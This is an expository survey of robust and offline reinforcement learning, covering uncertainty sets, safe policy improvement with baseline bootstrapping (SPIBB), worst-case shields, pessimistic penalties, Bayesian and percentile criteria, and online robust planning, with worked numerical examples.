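Sharing data narrows the range of each probability, but the adversary may still be able to choose the worst values in every state at once. Schnitzer and colleagues let it use different parameter values in different states, so their sets are still rectangular. They allow this because finding the best policy against one consistent choice of values is NP-hard in general.

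The earlier example with twenty bridges shows the difference. A gust blows with probability 0.1 on each bridge, and the unknown $w$ is the probability of a gust to the left. Suppose data have narrowed $w$ to between 0.04 and 0.06. A rectangular adversary can choose 0.06 on the bridges with a drop on the left and 0.04 on the others, which gives a survival probability of $0.94^{20}\approx 0.29$. This is much better than the 0.12 the planner could guarantee without data about $w$. If the adversary must use the same $w$ on every bridge, the guarantee rises to about 0.358. The planner can find the worst $w$ directly here because there is only one route and one parameter.

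Some uncertainty sets link states and still allow efficient planning. *Robust Markov Decision Process*, the 2018 paper with the example about patients' health, uses a factor model. Each transition distribution is a known weighted average of a few unknown distributions, called factors, that many states share. The adversary chooses each factor once for the whole model, independently of the other factors. This independence keeps the computation manageable. The planner has to know the weights, and the guarantee fails if a few factors cannot describe the real transitions.

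Another approach, which Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu proposed in 2012, limits how many transition probabilities can differ from their estimates. Take the crossing with twenty stretches of floor again, with an estimated survival probability of 0.99 on each and a lower limit of 0.914. If at most three stretches can be at the lower limit, the planner can guarantee a survival probability of

$$0.99^{17}\times 0.914^3\approx 0.64,$$

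compared with 0.16 for a fully rectangular set. To compute such a plan, the planner can add a counter to every state for the number of deviations the adversary has left. A limit of three makes the model four times as large. But the data don't justify treating the other seventeen estimates as exact, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the assumption that at most three are wrong.

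## Falling back on a trusted policy where data is thin

A planner can also make up for missing data with a policy that somebody already trusts. A hospital that wants to learn better treatment rules already follows some rules, and a warehouse robot usually comes with a hand-written program. The planner can keep this baseline policy wherever there is too little data to justify a change, and improve on it elsewhere.

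### Doing no worse than before

The name for this goal is safe policy improvement. From a fixed data set, the planner has to find a policy $\pi$ that, with high probability, does no worse than the baseline $\pi_b$, up to a stated slack $\alpha$:

$$\Pr\bigl(R(\pi,M)\ge R(\pi_b,M)-\alpha\bigr)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Here, a policy counts as "safe" if its expected reward is at least as high as the baseline's, whether or not it stays within a violation limit. Suppose the delivery robot's baseline is the long route, which earns 6.56 and never leads to a fall. Switching to the short route raises the expected reward to 9.5 but also raises the fall probability from 0 to 5%. The switch counts as a safe improvement even if the new policy breaks a violation limit of, say, 1%. A baseline that already breaks the limit also counts as safe under this definition.

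When only reward matters, the definition caps the reward lost to conservatism, $C(n)$. If the planner finds no improvement and keeps the baseline, $C(n)$ is the difference between the best policy's reward and the baseline's. When the guarantee holds, $C(n)$ can exceed that difference by at most $\alpha$, however few samples there are.

### Comparing two policies in the same model

The obvious check evaluates the two policies separately. The planner accepts a new policy only if its worst case is better than the baseline's best case:

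$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)\;>\;\max_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi_b,P).$$

Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, show that this test rejects good policies, because it judges the two policies in different models and only one model can be true. They propose optimising the worst-case difference instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\bigl[R(\pi,P)-R(\pi_b,P)\bigr].$$

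Regret here is how much less reward the new policy earns than the baseline. The baseline itself scores zero, so the maximum is never negative. Under coverage, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline in the true model.

The example has two states. In the first, the rewards and transitions are known. The baseline policy's action earns 0, an alternative policy's action earns 1, and both lead to the second state. There, both policies take the same action, which is worth +10 or −10 after discounting, depending on which of two models is true.

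| | Favourable model | Unfavourable model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The separate test compares the new policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, +10. It therefore rejects the new policy, although that policy earns 1 more than the baseline in either model. The baseline would fail this test against itself, because its worst return is −10. The planner that uses the worst-case difference between the two policies accepts the new policy, because that difference is +1.

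With more data, the new policy would eventually pass the separate test, but slowly. Suppose the second state's outcome is random, with an unknown probability of +10. The policy passes only when the interval for this probability is narrower than 0.05, which takes about 2,950 trials with a 95% Hoeffding interval. The planner would collect all this data about a state where the two policies behave identically.

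#### The cost in computing time

Petrik and colleagues prove that optimising the worst-case difference is NP-hard, even when the uncertainty set is rectangular by state-action pair. Finding the worst case for one given policy is already NP-hard. The adversary's goal is to lower the new policy's return and raise the baseline's, but in a state that both policies visit, it must choose the same probabilities for both. The best choice depends on how often each policy reaches that state, which in turn depends on the adversary's choices elsewhere.

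The best policy may also have to be random, as in the earlier example with a jammed door. With two possible models, one action might beat the baseline by 1 in the first model and equal it in the second, while another action does the reverse. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them then guarantees an expected gain of 0.5 in either model.

As a practical substitute, Petrik and colleagues treat the estimated transition probabilities of the baseline's own actions as exact. The baseline's reward is then the same in every model, and the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP. They argue that the baseline usually generated the data, so the effects of its actions are the best known, and that errors often affect the baseline and the new policy in the same way.

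But the guarantee depends on those estimates being right. Suppose the baseline's action really succeeds 90% of the time but succeeded in only 15 of 20 trials. The planner treats the observed 75% as exact and may switch to an action it can certify to succeed at least 80% of the time, even if that action really succeeds only 82% of the time.

The substitute did well in two experiments. The first was a grid problem based on customers' interactions with a website. With few samples, the point-estimate policy could be much worse than the baseline, while the substitute still improved on the baseline. A random policy had gathered the data, so there was no special reason to trust the estimates for the baseline's actions. In the second experiment, the planner bought and sold energy with a battery. The battery's physics was known, so the planner had to learn only how prices move between 10 levels instead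 of the transitions of 1,000 state-action pairs. The substitute did best in most cases, but each result averages only five runs.

### Copying the baseline action by action

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, avoid the hard optimisation problem with a simpler rule. Their method, SPIBB, works as follows:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the data.
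2. Put every pair with fewer than $N_\wedge$ visits on a list of uncertain pairs.
3. For each pair on the list, give the action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest value in the point-estimate model.
5. Recompute the values for the new policy and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

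The paper illustrates steps 3 and 4 with one state and four actions. Actions 1 and 4 have too few visits.

| Action | Estimated value | Enough visits? | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 has the highest estimated value, but that estimate comes from too little data, so SPIBB keeps the action's probability at the baseline's 0.2. The estimated average value rises from 2.6 under the baseline to 3.0 under SPIBB. A planner that used only the point estimates would always take action 4, for an estimated value of 4.0.

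The variant in the last column may take uncertain actions less often than the baseline, but never more often. It has no formal guarantee of improvement, yet it did better than the original method in most of the paper's experiments, probably because a sensible baseline seldom takes bad actions, so the actions with few visits tend to be worse than average. When a random policy collected the data instead, the original method did slightly better.

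#### Why copying helps

SPIBB does not need a good estimate of what each rare action does, because the data show what happens when the baseline takes over. Suppose a well-sampled action has led 100 times to a state where the baseline then chose among ten actions, each about ten times. Ten samples give little information about any one action, but there are 100 examples of the baseline continuing from that state. The proof uses this by treating the baseline's rare actions as part of the environment, so it requires that the baseline collected the data.

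With probability at least $1-\delta$, SPIBB's policy is no worse than the baseline up to a slack of

$$\alpha=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}\;-\;\text{estimated gain},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute return, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and the estimated gain is the improvement over the baseline in the point-estimate model.

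This guarantee needs an enormous amount of data to be useful. The paper's main test problem has 25 states, four actions, $\gamma=0.95$ and returns between 0 and 1. With $\delta=0.05$ and a threshold of 20 visits, the first term is about 128, which is larger than any possible loss, so the guarantee is empty. Reducing that term to 0.1 requires a threshold of about 33 million visits. With any realistic data set, every pair would be on the uncertain list and SPIBB would return the baseline.

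Under a related bound, planning from the point estimate alone comes within 0.1 of the best policy if the data contain about 8.2 million visits to each of the 100 state-action pairs. If the planner knew that every move has only four possible outcomes, the number would still be about 3.5 million.

### Robust planning and SPIBB on a small grid

In that test problem, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from one corner to the opposite one and receives a reward of 1 when it arrives. It moves in the intended direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. The baseline has an expected return of 0.4, and the best policy has 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated data sets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, repeated the experiment 100,000 times, and reported the average return and the average over the worst 1% of runs.

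The robust planner used L1 sets, and its policy had to pass the separate test before it could replace the baseline. The policy failed on every data set with fewer than 50,000 trajectories, so the planner kept the baseline throughout the experiment. It therefore lost 0.2 in return to conservatism, a third of the best possible return.

The researchers also plotted the robust policy without the test. It did worse than the point-estimate policy, both on average and in the worst runs, because it stayed near the centre of the grid instead of going to the goal. Their explanation is that the data contain many visits to the centre, where a reward of zero is fairly certain, but far fewer visits near the goal, where the planner must allow for bad outcomes. The paper's uncertainty set covers rewards as well as transitions, which would explain how a rarely tried action can look worse than a certain reward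 of zero.

Planning from the point estimate improved on the baseline on average, but its worst runs were disastrous, sometimes even with large data sets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large data set may contain only one or two examples of them. If an action happened to turn out well in those few examples, the planner would rely on it. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs, except when the threshold was low and the data set had only ten trajectories.

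This 2019 result is limited evidence about worst-case planning in general. The L1 sets allowed a move to end in any of the 25 cells, and narrower sets would have made the robust planner less cautious. The separate test added further caution. The two methods also faced different standards. The robust planner failed a test that would have given it a valid guarantee, while SPIBB ran with thresholds far too low for its own guarantee to be meaningful, so its good results on the grid are an empirical finding.

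The comparison also left out the substitute algorithm that Petrik and colleagues proposed. The baselines in these experiments took every action with some probability, so that algorithm would have treated every estimate as exact and become ordinary point-estimate planning.

#### Larger problems and softer thresholds

A version of SPIBB for neural networks replaces exact counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contain. Laroche and colleagues tested it on a simulated helicopter with data sets of 10,000 to 30,000 transitions. An ordinary deep learning method produced policies that performed much worse than the baseline on average. The SPIBB version improved average performance, and with thresholds of eight or more it also improved performance in the worst 10% of runs. The formal guarantee covers only problems with finitely many states, so it doesn't apply here.

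A fixed threshold is crude because, if it is 20, an action with 19 visits gets the same treatment as one with none. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) instead limits how far the policy may move from the baseline according to the model's uncertainty at each point. The planner can then try an uncertain action slightly more often than the baseline does. The paper proves that this is still safe and reports significantly better results than earlier methods.

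### Adding a worst-case shield

SPIBB copies the baseline's dangerous actions along with its useful ones. To prevent this, Galesloot and colleagues combine it with their shield, which blocks actions whose worst-case risk exceeds a threshold. The shield first changes the baseline by redistributing the probability of blocked actions equally among the permitted ones. SPIBB then improves on this shielded baseline but cannot reintroduce a blocked action, however often that action appears in the data.

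In the example with four actions, suppose the shield blocks action 1. The shielded baseline then takes actions 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23. Action 4 still has too few visits, so SPIBB keeps its probability at 0.23 and gives the remaining 0.77 to action 3.

The improvement guarantee now compares the new policy with the shielded baseline. If the shield mistakenly blocks a high-reward action, the new policy may receive less reward than the original baseline without violating the guarantee.

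The table lists the four benchmarks. An action needs more visits than the number in the third column before SPIBB may change its probability.

| Benchmark | States | Visit threshold | Permitted worst-case risk | Share of random actions in baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs with traps | 50 (100 in the paper's text) | 3 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Wet Chicken, a boat near a waterfall | 26 | 7 | 0.20 | 95% |
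| Frozen Lake | 64 | 3 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Pacman with two ghosts | about 118,000 | 3 | 0.01 | 50% |

The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average return and the average of the ten worst runs. They also added the shield to a second method, which penalises actions with uncertain values. With small data sets, shielding improved both measures. With large data sets, shielded and unshielded methods usually performed about equally well. The difference was largest in Pacman, where the ten worst shielded runs had a higher average return than the full set of unshielded runs at every data set size.

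#### How more caution can bring more reward

These results are consistent with the idea that caution reduces reward. $C(n)$ is measured against the best safe policy, but the experiments compare a cautious policy with one that another method learned from the same few trajectories, and that policy can be much worse than the best safe one.

Suppose a robot's baseline policy chooses at random between a corridor, which always earns 0.6, and a shortcut, which earns 1 if the robot gets through and −1 if it crashes. The robot has tried each route only twice, so SPIBB copies the baseline. The planner's floor plan shows that the corridor is completely safe, so a shield with a 5% violation limit permits the corridor and blocks the shortcut.

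| Shortcut's true crash probability | SPIBB | SPIBB with shield | Best safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the shield doubles the reward because it removes a bad action that SPIBB would have copied. In the second, it lowers the reward from 0.78 to 0.60. Two trials are too few to distinguish the two cases. Whether a shield raises reward therefore depends on how often the actions it blocks are really bad.

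In the benchmarks, the actions the shield blocked were probably bad most of the time, because at least half of the baseline's behaviour was random and unsafe states carried a negative reward. Galesloot and colleagues similarly explain that a learner with little data is more likely to choose harmful actions by mistake, and the shield removes many of these. The shield also makes the baseline safer, which matters most when SPIBB copies nearly all of it.

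The shield also uses a known graph of which transitions can occur, while the point-estimate model contains only those that appeared in the data. In three of the benchmarks, SPIBB can change an action after four visits. At that point, the Hoeffding intervals are so wide that they rule out nothing, so the shield's assessment of that action depends almost entirely on the graph. Part of the gain may therefore come from the graph rather than from caution. An unshielded method with the same graph would have been a useful comparison.

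More data sometimes lowered the reward of the shielded baseline. As the intervals narrowed, the fixed risk threshold allowed more actions, and the baseline's random part began to take them again. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen thresholds that work well for small data sets, so the experiments favour shielding where it helped most.

### When the baseline is poor or unknown

The benefit of a fallback depends on the quality of the trusted policy. Laroche and colleagues tested this on randomly generated MDPs with baselines of varying quality. When the baseline was close to the best policy, only SPIBB avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. When the baseline was barely better than random behaviour, planning from the point estimate did better on average and in the worst runs, and SPIBB was too cautious with small data sets. With a poor baseline, planning from the data risks little,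 and copying the baseline repeats its mistakes.

Sometimes a baseline exists but nobody can write it down, for example because doctors or farmers made the decisions in the data. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) uses the data to estimate how often people took each action in each state, and lets SPIBB copy those frequencies. The paper proves that the new policy still improves safely on the true baseline, and reports little loss of performance compared with knowing the baseline exactly. But this doesn't help if the people took too many risks, or if a new robot has no earlier policy.

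Collecting more data with the baseline may not remove the loss either. Suppose SPIBB needs 20 samples of an action in a state before it may take that action more often than the baseline does. If the baseline takes the action once in every 1,000 visits to the state, collecting those samples requires about 20,000 visits. An action that the baseline never takes is never sampled, so SPIBB never takes it either, even if it is the best one available. Someone would have to try it deliberately, and the baseline's safety record would not cover those trials.

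## Penalties, averages and percentiles instead of the worst case

A robot with no trusted policy to fall back on still has to decide how far to rely on an action it has rarely tried. Suppose it can open a door by method A, which has succeeded in 500 of 1,000 trials, or by method B, which has succeeded in 7 of 10. The lower limits of the 95% Hoeffding intervals are 0.46 for A and 0.27 for B, so a worst-case planner chooses A. But a Bayesian with a uniform prior would give B about an 89% chance of being better.

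Four families of methods handle this conflict differently from worst-case planning. One subtracts a penalty wherever data are scarce. Another averages over the plausible models or uses a percentile of them. A third, online robust methods, does some of the computation while the agent acts. The last trains the agent under deliberately difficult or varied conditions.

### Subtracting a penalty

Many offline methods plan with the point estimate $\hat P$ but lower the value of each action by a penalty $b(s,a)$:

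$$\hat Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s,a,s')\,\hat V(s')-b(s,a).$$

The penalty typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the state-action pair $(s,a)$ occurs in the data. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) point out that this is the bonus online algorithms add to encourage exploration, with its sign flipped.

For the two doors, a penalty equal to the Hoeffding half-width takes 0.04 off A and 0.43 off B, which gives the same limits and the same choice as worst-case planning. The two approaches also agree over many steps if only the rewards are uncertain. Grand-Clément shows that, when the transition probabilities are known, a policy's return is linear in the rewards:

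$$R(\pi,r)=\sum_{s,a}\mu^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

Here $\mu^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose each reward can lie anywhere between $\hat r(s,a)-b(s,a)$ and $\hat r(s,a)+b(s,a)$, independently of the others. Since $\mu^{\pi}$ is never negative, the adversary's best choice is the lower end of every range, whatever the policy, so

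$$\min_r R(\pi,r)=\sum_{s,a}\mu^{\pi}(s,a)\,\bigl[\hat r(s,a)-b(s,a)\bigr].$$

This is the policy's return in an ordinary MDP with penalised rewards. The robust problem is therefore the same as the penalty problem, and any standard solver can solve it.

With uncertain transitions, the two agree only if the penalty equals the harm that the adversary can do, which is

$$b(s,a)=\gamma\Bigl[\sum_{s'}\hat P(s,a,s')\,\hat V(s')-\min_{q\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\sum_{s'}q(s')\,\hat V(s')\Bigr].$$

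This harm depends on the values of the next states as well as on the number of visits. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the robot has tried an action with two outcomes 100 times. A Hoeffding interval lets the adversary move 0.136 of the probability. If the next states are worth 5 and 6, this lowers the action's value by $0.9\times 0.136\times 1\approx 0.12$. A penalty that depends only on the count has to allow for next-state values anywhere between 0 and 10, so it has to be about 1.22, which is more than the robot can earn in a step. A smaller penalty may work better in practice, but it would not cover every possible error.

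#### Why good data along one policy are enough

Jin and colleagues explain what the penalty achieves by splitting the loss into parts. They consider episodes of $H$ steps without discounting. Let $\iota_h(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ at step $h$ in the true model and then receiving the estimated value of the next state, minus the planner's estimate $\hat Q_h(s,a)$. If the planner always picks the action with the highest estimate, its policy $\hat\pi$ loses at most

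$$-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\bigl[\iota_h\bigr]\;+\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\bigl[\iota_h\bigr]$$

compared with the best policy $\pi^*$. The first sum is the amount by which the planner overestimates its own policy. Jin and colleagues call it spurious correlation, because it arises when a poor course of action happens to look good in the data. The second sum is the intrinsic uncertainty about the best policy.

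Suppose the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error for every state-action pair. Then $\iota_h$ lies between zero and twice the penalty. The first sum cannot add to the loss, and the second gives

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\bigl[b_h(s_h,a_h)\bigr].$$

The expectation is taken over the states and actions that the best policy uses, so the bound depends only on the data about those states and actions.

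Suppose the robot knows 100 ways to open the door. One has a true success rate of 0.6 and has been tried 1,000 times. The other 99 have a true rate of 0.5 and have been tried ten times each. At least one of the 99 will almost certainly show seven or more successes, so a planner that relies on observed frequencies will choose a worse method. If the planner instead subtracts Hoeffding penalties that hold jointly for all 100 methods at 95% confidence, even a method that succeeded in all ten trials scores only 0.36. The well-tested method scores about 0.54, so the planner chooses it.

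But if one of the 99 had a true success rate of 0.9, the planner would still reject it, whatever the ten trials showed, and lose 0.3 in every run. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) state this limit in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*. In certain settings, their conservative update finds approximately the best policy within the part of the state-action space that the data explored. The loss relative to that policy can be small even when $C(n)$ is large, because $C(n)$ compares the planner with the best safe policy anywhere.

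When the penalty is at least as large as the errors, the estimated return is also a lower bound on the true return. But this bound does not limit the probability of a violation unless the planner treats violations as a separate constraint.

### Averaging over the plausible models

A Bayesian planner can use its posterior directly and maximise the expected return:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{M\sim\text{posterior}}\bigl[R(\pi,M)\bigr].$$

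With a uniform prior, the posterior mean success rate is 0.50 for A and $8/12\approx 0.67$ for B, so this planner chooses B. Averaged over the posterior, choosing B loses about 0.008 in success rate compared with always choosing the better method, while choosing A loses about 0.175. Someone who accepts the prior and cares only about the average number of successes has little reason to choose A.

In problems with several steps, averaging the returns is different from averaging the models. Suppose a lock either always opens or never does, and the two are equally likely. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, so the robot gets in within ten attempts with probability 0.999. The true probability is 0.5, however often it tries. The Bayesian planner gets this right because it keeps the same model for a whole run. Its policy can also adapt during the run, for example by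 trying another door after one failure.

#### Percentiles

The percentile criterion, which Erick Delage and Shie Mannor proposed for MDPs in 2010, also uses a posterior but asks for more security. The planner looks for the highest return $y$ that some policy reaches with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y\qquad\text{such that}\qquad \Pr_{M\sim\text{posterior}}\bigl(R(\pi,M)\ge y\bigr)\ge 1-\delta.$$

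For the two doors, the planner's choice depends on $\delta$. At 5%, A guarantees 0.474 and B guarantees 0.436, so the planner chooses A. At 10%, the figures are 0.480 and 0.489, so it chooses B. The choice switches between 8% and 9%, and the operator has no basis in the data for setting $\delta$ above or below that point.

A percentile is usually less cautious than a worst case with the same stated confidence. If an uncertainty set contains 95% of the posterior probability, a policy's worst case over the set cannot exceed its 5th percentile, but it can be far below it. For example, the robot that has to cross twenty stretches of floor fell once in 100 trials on each stretch. With independent uniform priors, the posterior probability is 95% that its chance of completing the crossing is at least 0.60, compared with the rectangular worst case of 0.16.

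Penalties can be too cautious for the same reason. Suppose a route has twenty rewards with independent normal posteriors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The 5th percentile of their sum is 0.74 below its mean, but a planner that replaces each reward with its own 5th percentile subtracts 3.29 from that mean.

This improvement makes planning harder. To evaluate one policy, the planner can draw many models from the posterior, compute the policy's return in each, and sort the results. But there is no simple equivalent of the robust Bellman equation for finding the best policy, because each draw fixes the probabilities in every state together. The guarantee also depends on the prior, as it does for Bayesian uncertainty sets.

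#### Soft-robust objectives

Soft-robust objectives lie between the average and the worst case. One version, from earlier work by Esther Derman and co-authors, puts a fixed distribution on the uncertainty set and maximises the average return under it. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting policy as a compromise between an aggressive policy and a robust one.

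A weighted sum of the average and the worst case has a similar effect. With posterior means for the average and Hoeffding limits for the worst case, the robot switches from A to B once the average gets more than about 53% of the weight. An operator can use the weight to express a preference, but the weighted sum is neither a lower bound on the robot's reward nor a forecast of it.

### Updating the set while the agent acts

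Data collected during use can reduce the need for caution, but only if the method updates on them. Derman and colleagues propose URBE, an algorithm for agents in environments whose dynamics may change. URBE keeps a posterior over the transition probabilities and places an L1 ball around the posterior mean for each state-action pair. As the agent acts, URBE recenters each ball on the new mean and recomputes the robust values.

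To make the agent explore, the program adds a random amount to each robust value and then picks the action with the highest total:

$$a=\arg\max_{b}\Bigl(\hat Q(s,b)+\zeta_b\sqrt{w(s,b)}\Bigr).$$

Here $\zeta_b$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution, and $w(s,b)$ is an upper bound on the posterior variance of the robust value. An action with little data has a large $w$, so it sometimes scores highest even if its worst case is poor. This addresses the problem that a cautious agent never gathers the evidence that would justify trying an action.

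Derman and colleagues, however, keep the radius of each ball fixed because recomputing the best radius as data arrive would be too hard. Although the randomness fades with experience, the worst-case allowance remains, so the policy can keep losing reward however much the agent learns.

The version for neural networks, DQN-URBE, simplifies the method further by fixing the whole uncertainty set and keeping only the exploration bonus. One test used a Mars rover on a 10 × 10 grid. Each move towards the goal had a 0.5% chance of ending the run in failure, so a trip of 18 moves would succeed about 91% of the time. The uncertainty set consisted of 15 failure probabilities sampled between 0 and 1. A standard robust agent avoided failure by never moving towards the goal.

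That behaviour is reasonable given the set. If the 15 probabilities came from a uniform distribution, the largest would be about 0.94 on average, and an agent that expects 94% of its moves to end in disaster is right not to cross the grid. DQN-URBE did reach the goal, and it coped with higher failure rates better than agents that ignored robustness. Its set was also fixed, so the improvement came from the exploration bonus rather than a narrower set. The researchers acknowledge that the neural network version violates several assumptions of their theory, so it has no certificate.

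#### Planning from the current state only

Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, use a different kind of online method. Their algorithm, robust sparse sampling, doesn't compute a policy for every state in advance. Before each move, it builds a tree of possible futures from the robot's current state:

1. For each action, draw $C$ next states from the learned simulator.
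2. Repeat this from each of those states until the tree is $H$ steps deep.
3. Work back from the ends of the tree, replacing the average value of the sampled next states with a worst-case average.
4. Take the action with the highest worst-case value.

The worst case in step 3 allows the true distribution to differ from the simulator's by a total variation distance of up to $\rho$. The algorithm assumes that the environment has a failure state worth nothing, so the planner can compute the worst case by treating the best fraction $\rho$ of the samples as failures. With 50 samples and $\rho=0.2$, the ten best outcomes count as zero.

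Shazman and colleagues tested this on an 8 × 8 frozen lake where the simulator overstated the agent's control next to holes. With an error of 0.1, the robust planner scored 0.177 and an ordinary one 0.172, a difference well within the sampling error. With an error of 0.6, the robust planner scored 0.118 and the ordinary one 0.080. A planner with the true probabilities scored 0.249. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the robust planner did worse than the ordinary one when the unmodelled noise was low and better when it was high.

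These comparisons favour the robust planner because the researchers specified which states were uncertain and used the ordinary average elsewhere. The algorithm also needs $\rho$ as an input, which the researchers say is difficult to estimate in real applications. It does not gather data to reduce $\rho$, although an operator could lower the value as evidence accumulates.

Their theorem guarantees a policy whose worst-case value is within any chosen distance of the best achievable one. The computing time doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. On the frozen lake, four actions with 50 samples each and a depth of three already give $200^3$, or eight million, branches per decision. With the same discount factor of 0.99, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would require a depth of 339, so the theorem gives no useful bound for the planner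 in the experiment.

### Training under hard or varied conditions

In adversarial training, a second learner disturbs the agent during practice, for example by pushing a simulated robot or changing the friction under its wheels. The agent learns to do well despite the disturbances. In domain randomisation, the simulator sets quantities such as friction at random for each practice run, and the agent learns to do well on average across runs.

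Both methods need limits on the disturbances. Designers usually set these before training, so they act like an uncertainty set of fixed size. Suppose a designer allows the fall probability on a short route to be anywhere from 0 to 25%, while the robot's violation limit is 10%. An agent trained against the worst case plans for a risk of 25%. With uniform randomisation, the average risk is 12.5%. Both risks exceed the limit, so either agent has to avoid the route in at least some runs, even if the true fall probability is below 10%.

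If the robot later completes 10,000 trials with a fall rate of 5%, the trained policy doesn't change until the designer narrows the range and trains again. More simulated practice doesn't help, as with other sets of fixed size. An agent with a memory can recover some of the reward by adapting to what it observes during a run, but its training still reflects the original range.

Domain randomisation thus resembles the Bayesian average with a prior that is never updated. Adversarial training resembles worst-case planning, but a learned opponent may miss the most harmful disturbance. Without a proof, the agent's performance against that opponent is only a test result and does not guarantee its worst-case performance.

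### Does scarce data call for pessimism?

Penalties and worst-case planning both assume that an agent should avoid what it doesn't know. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested this assumption in the simplest setting, a bandit, where the agent makes one choice among several options and has a fixed number of past trials of each. They study every rule of the form

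$$\text{choose the option with the highest}\quad \hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the observed average reward of option $i$ and $n_i$ is its number of trials. A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, a positive one gives an optimistic rule, and zero means going by the observed averages.

They prove that, within a suitable range of $\alpha$, all these rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no rule can have a much smaller expected loss in its own worst environment. This worst-case expected loss is on the order of $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of trials of the least tested option.

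The two-door example shows why. Door A has succeeded in 500 of 1,000 trials, door B has been tried ten times, and both rules use 95% Hoeffding intervals. The pessimistic rule chooses B only if it succeeded at least nine times. If B's true rate is 0.8, this rule picks the worse door in 62% of data sets and loses 0.3 each time. The optimistic rule chooses B after as few as two successes, so it makes the same error equally often, and loses the same amount each time, if B's true rate is 0.2. Choosing the door with the higher observed average would lose at most about 0.01 on average in either environment. The theorem ignores constant factors, which can matter a great deal when samples are few.

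Xiao and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that does as well as possible in one environment will do far worse than necessary in another. They present this as a challenge to claims that pessimism is optimal, including the one by Jin and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because Jin and colleagues measure the loss against how well the data cover the best policy. Pessimism does well by that measure when the best option is well tested. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of trials and allow any option to be the best, including one that has rarely been tried.

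#### When pessimism has the advantage

Their paper nevertheless gives a reason to prefer pessimism when there are many options. The pessimistic rule needs only one good option with plenty of data. The optimistic rule needs plenty of data on all the options that are worse than a good one, or it may choose one of them. Suppose that $m$ of $k$ options, picked at random, have unlimited data and the rest have one trial each. The upper bound on the loss is then lower for the pessimistic rule with probability at least

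$$1-\frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}.$$

With two options, this is only 50%. With ten options, five of them well tested, it is 99.6%. The calculation compares upper bounds rather than actual losses, but each rule also did best in some simulations with 100 options. Pessimism did best when past decision-makers had often chosen a good option, and optimism did best when they had neglected the good ones.

Xiao and colleagues try to justify pessimism more formally by weighting each environment by how hard it is to predict the value of the best option. Pessimistic rules are optimal by this criterion. But a rule can score well by it despite large losses where the best option has little data, so the criterion already contains much of the preference it is supposed to justify.

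#### A method without penalties

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bayesian average to larger problems. Its first example is a two-armed bandit with data on only one arm, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, an agent always plays that arm. The Bayesian agent briefly tries the unknown arm and keeps playing it if it pays well.

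Suppose the agent has 100 plays, tries the unknown arm ten times, and keeps playing it if it pays out at least six times. The agent collects about 90 payouts instead of 50 if that arm pays with probability 0.9, and about 46 if it pays with probability 0.1.

Adaptation can even improve a worst-case guarantee. In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, one of two actions always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the agent isn't told which. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that cannot observe its rewards can guarantee an expected return of 5 by tossing a coin at every step. An agent that observes its first reward can choose the right action from then on, so its expected return is $0.5+0.9/0.1=9.5$. The advantage disappears if the adversary may also choose rewards between 0 and 1, since it can then make both actions give 0.5.

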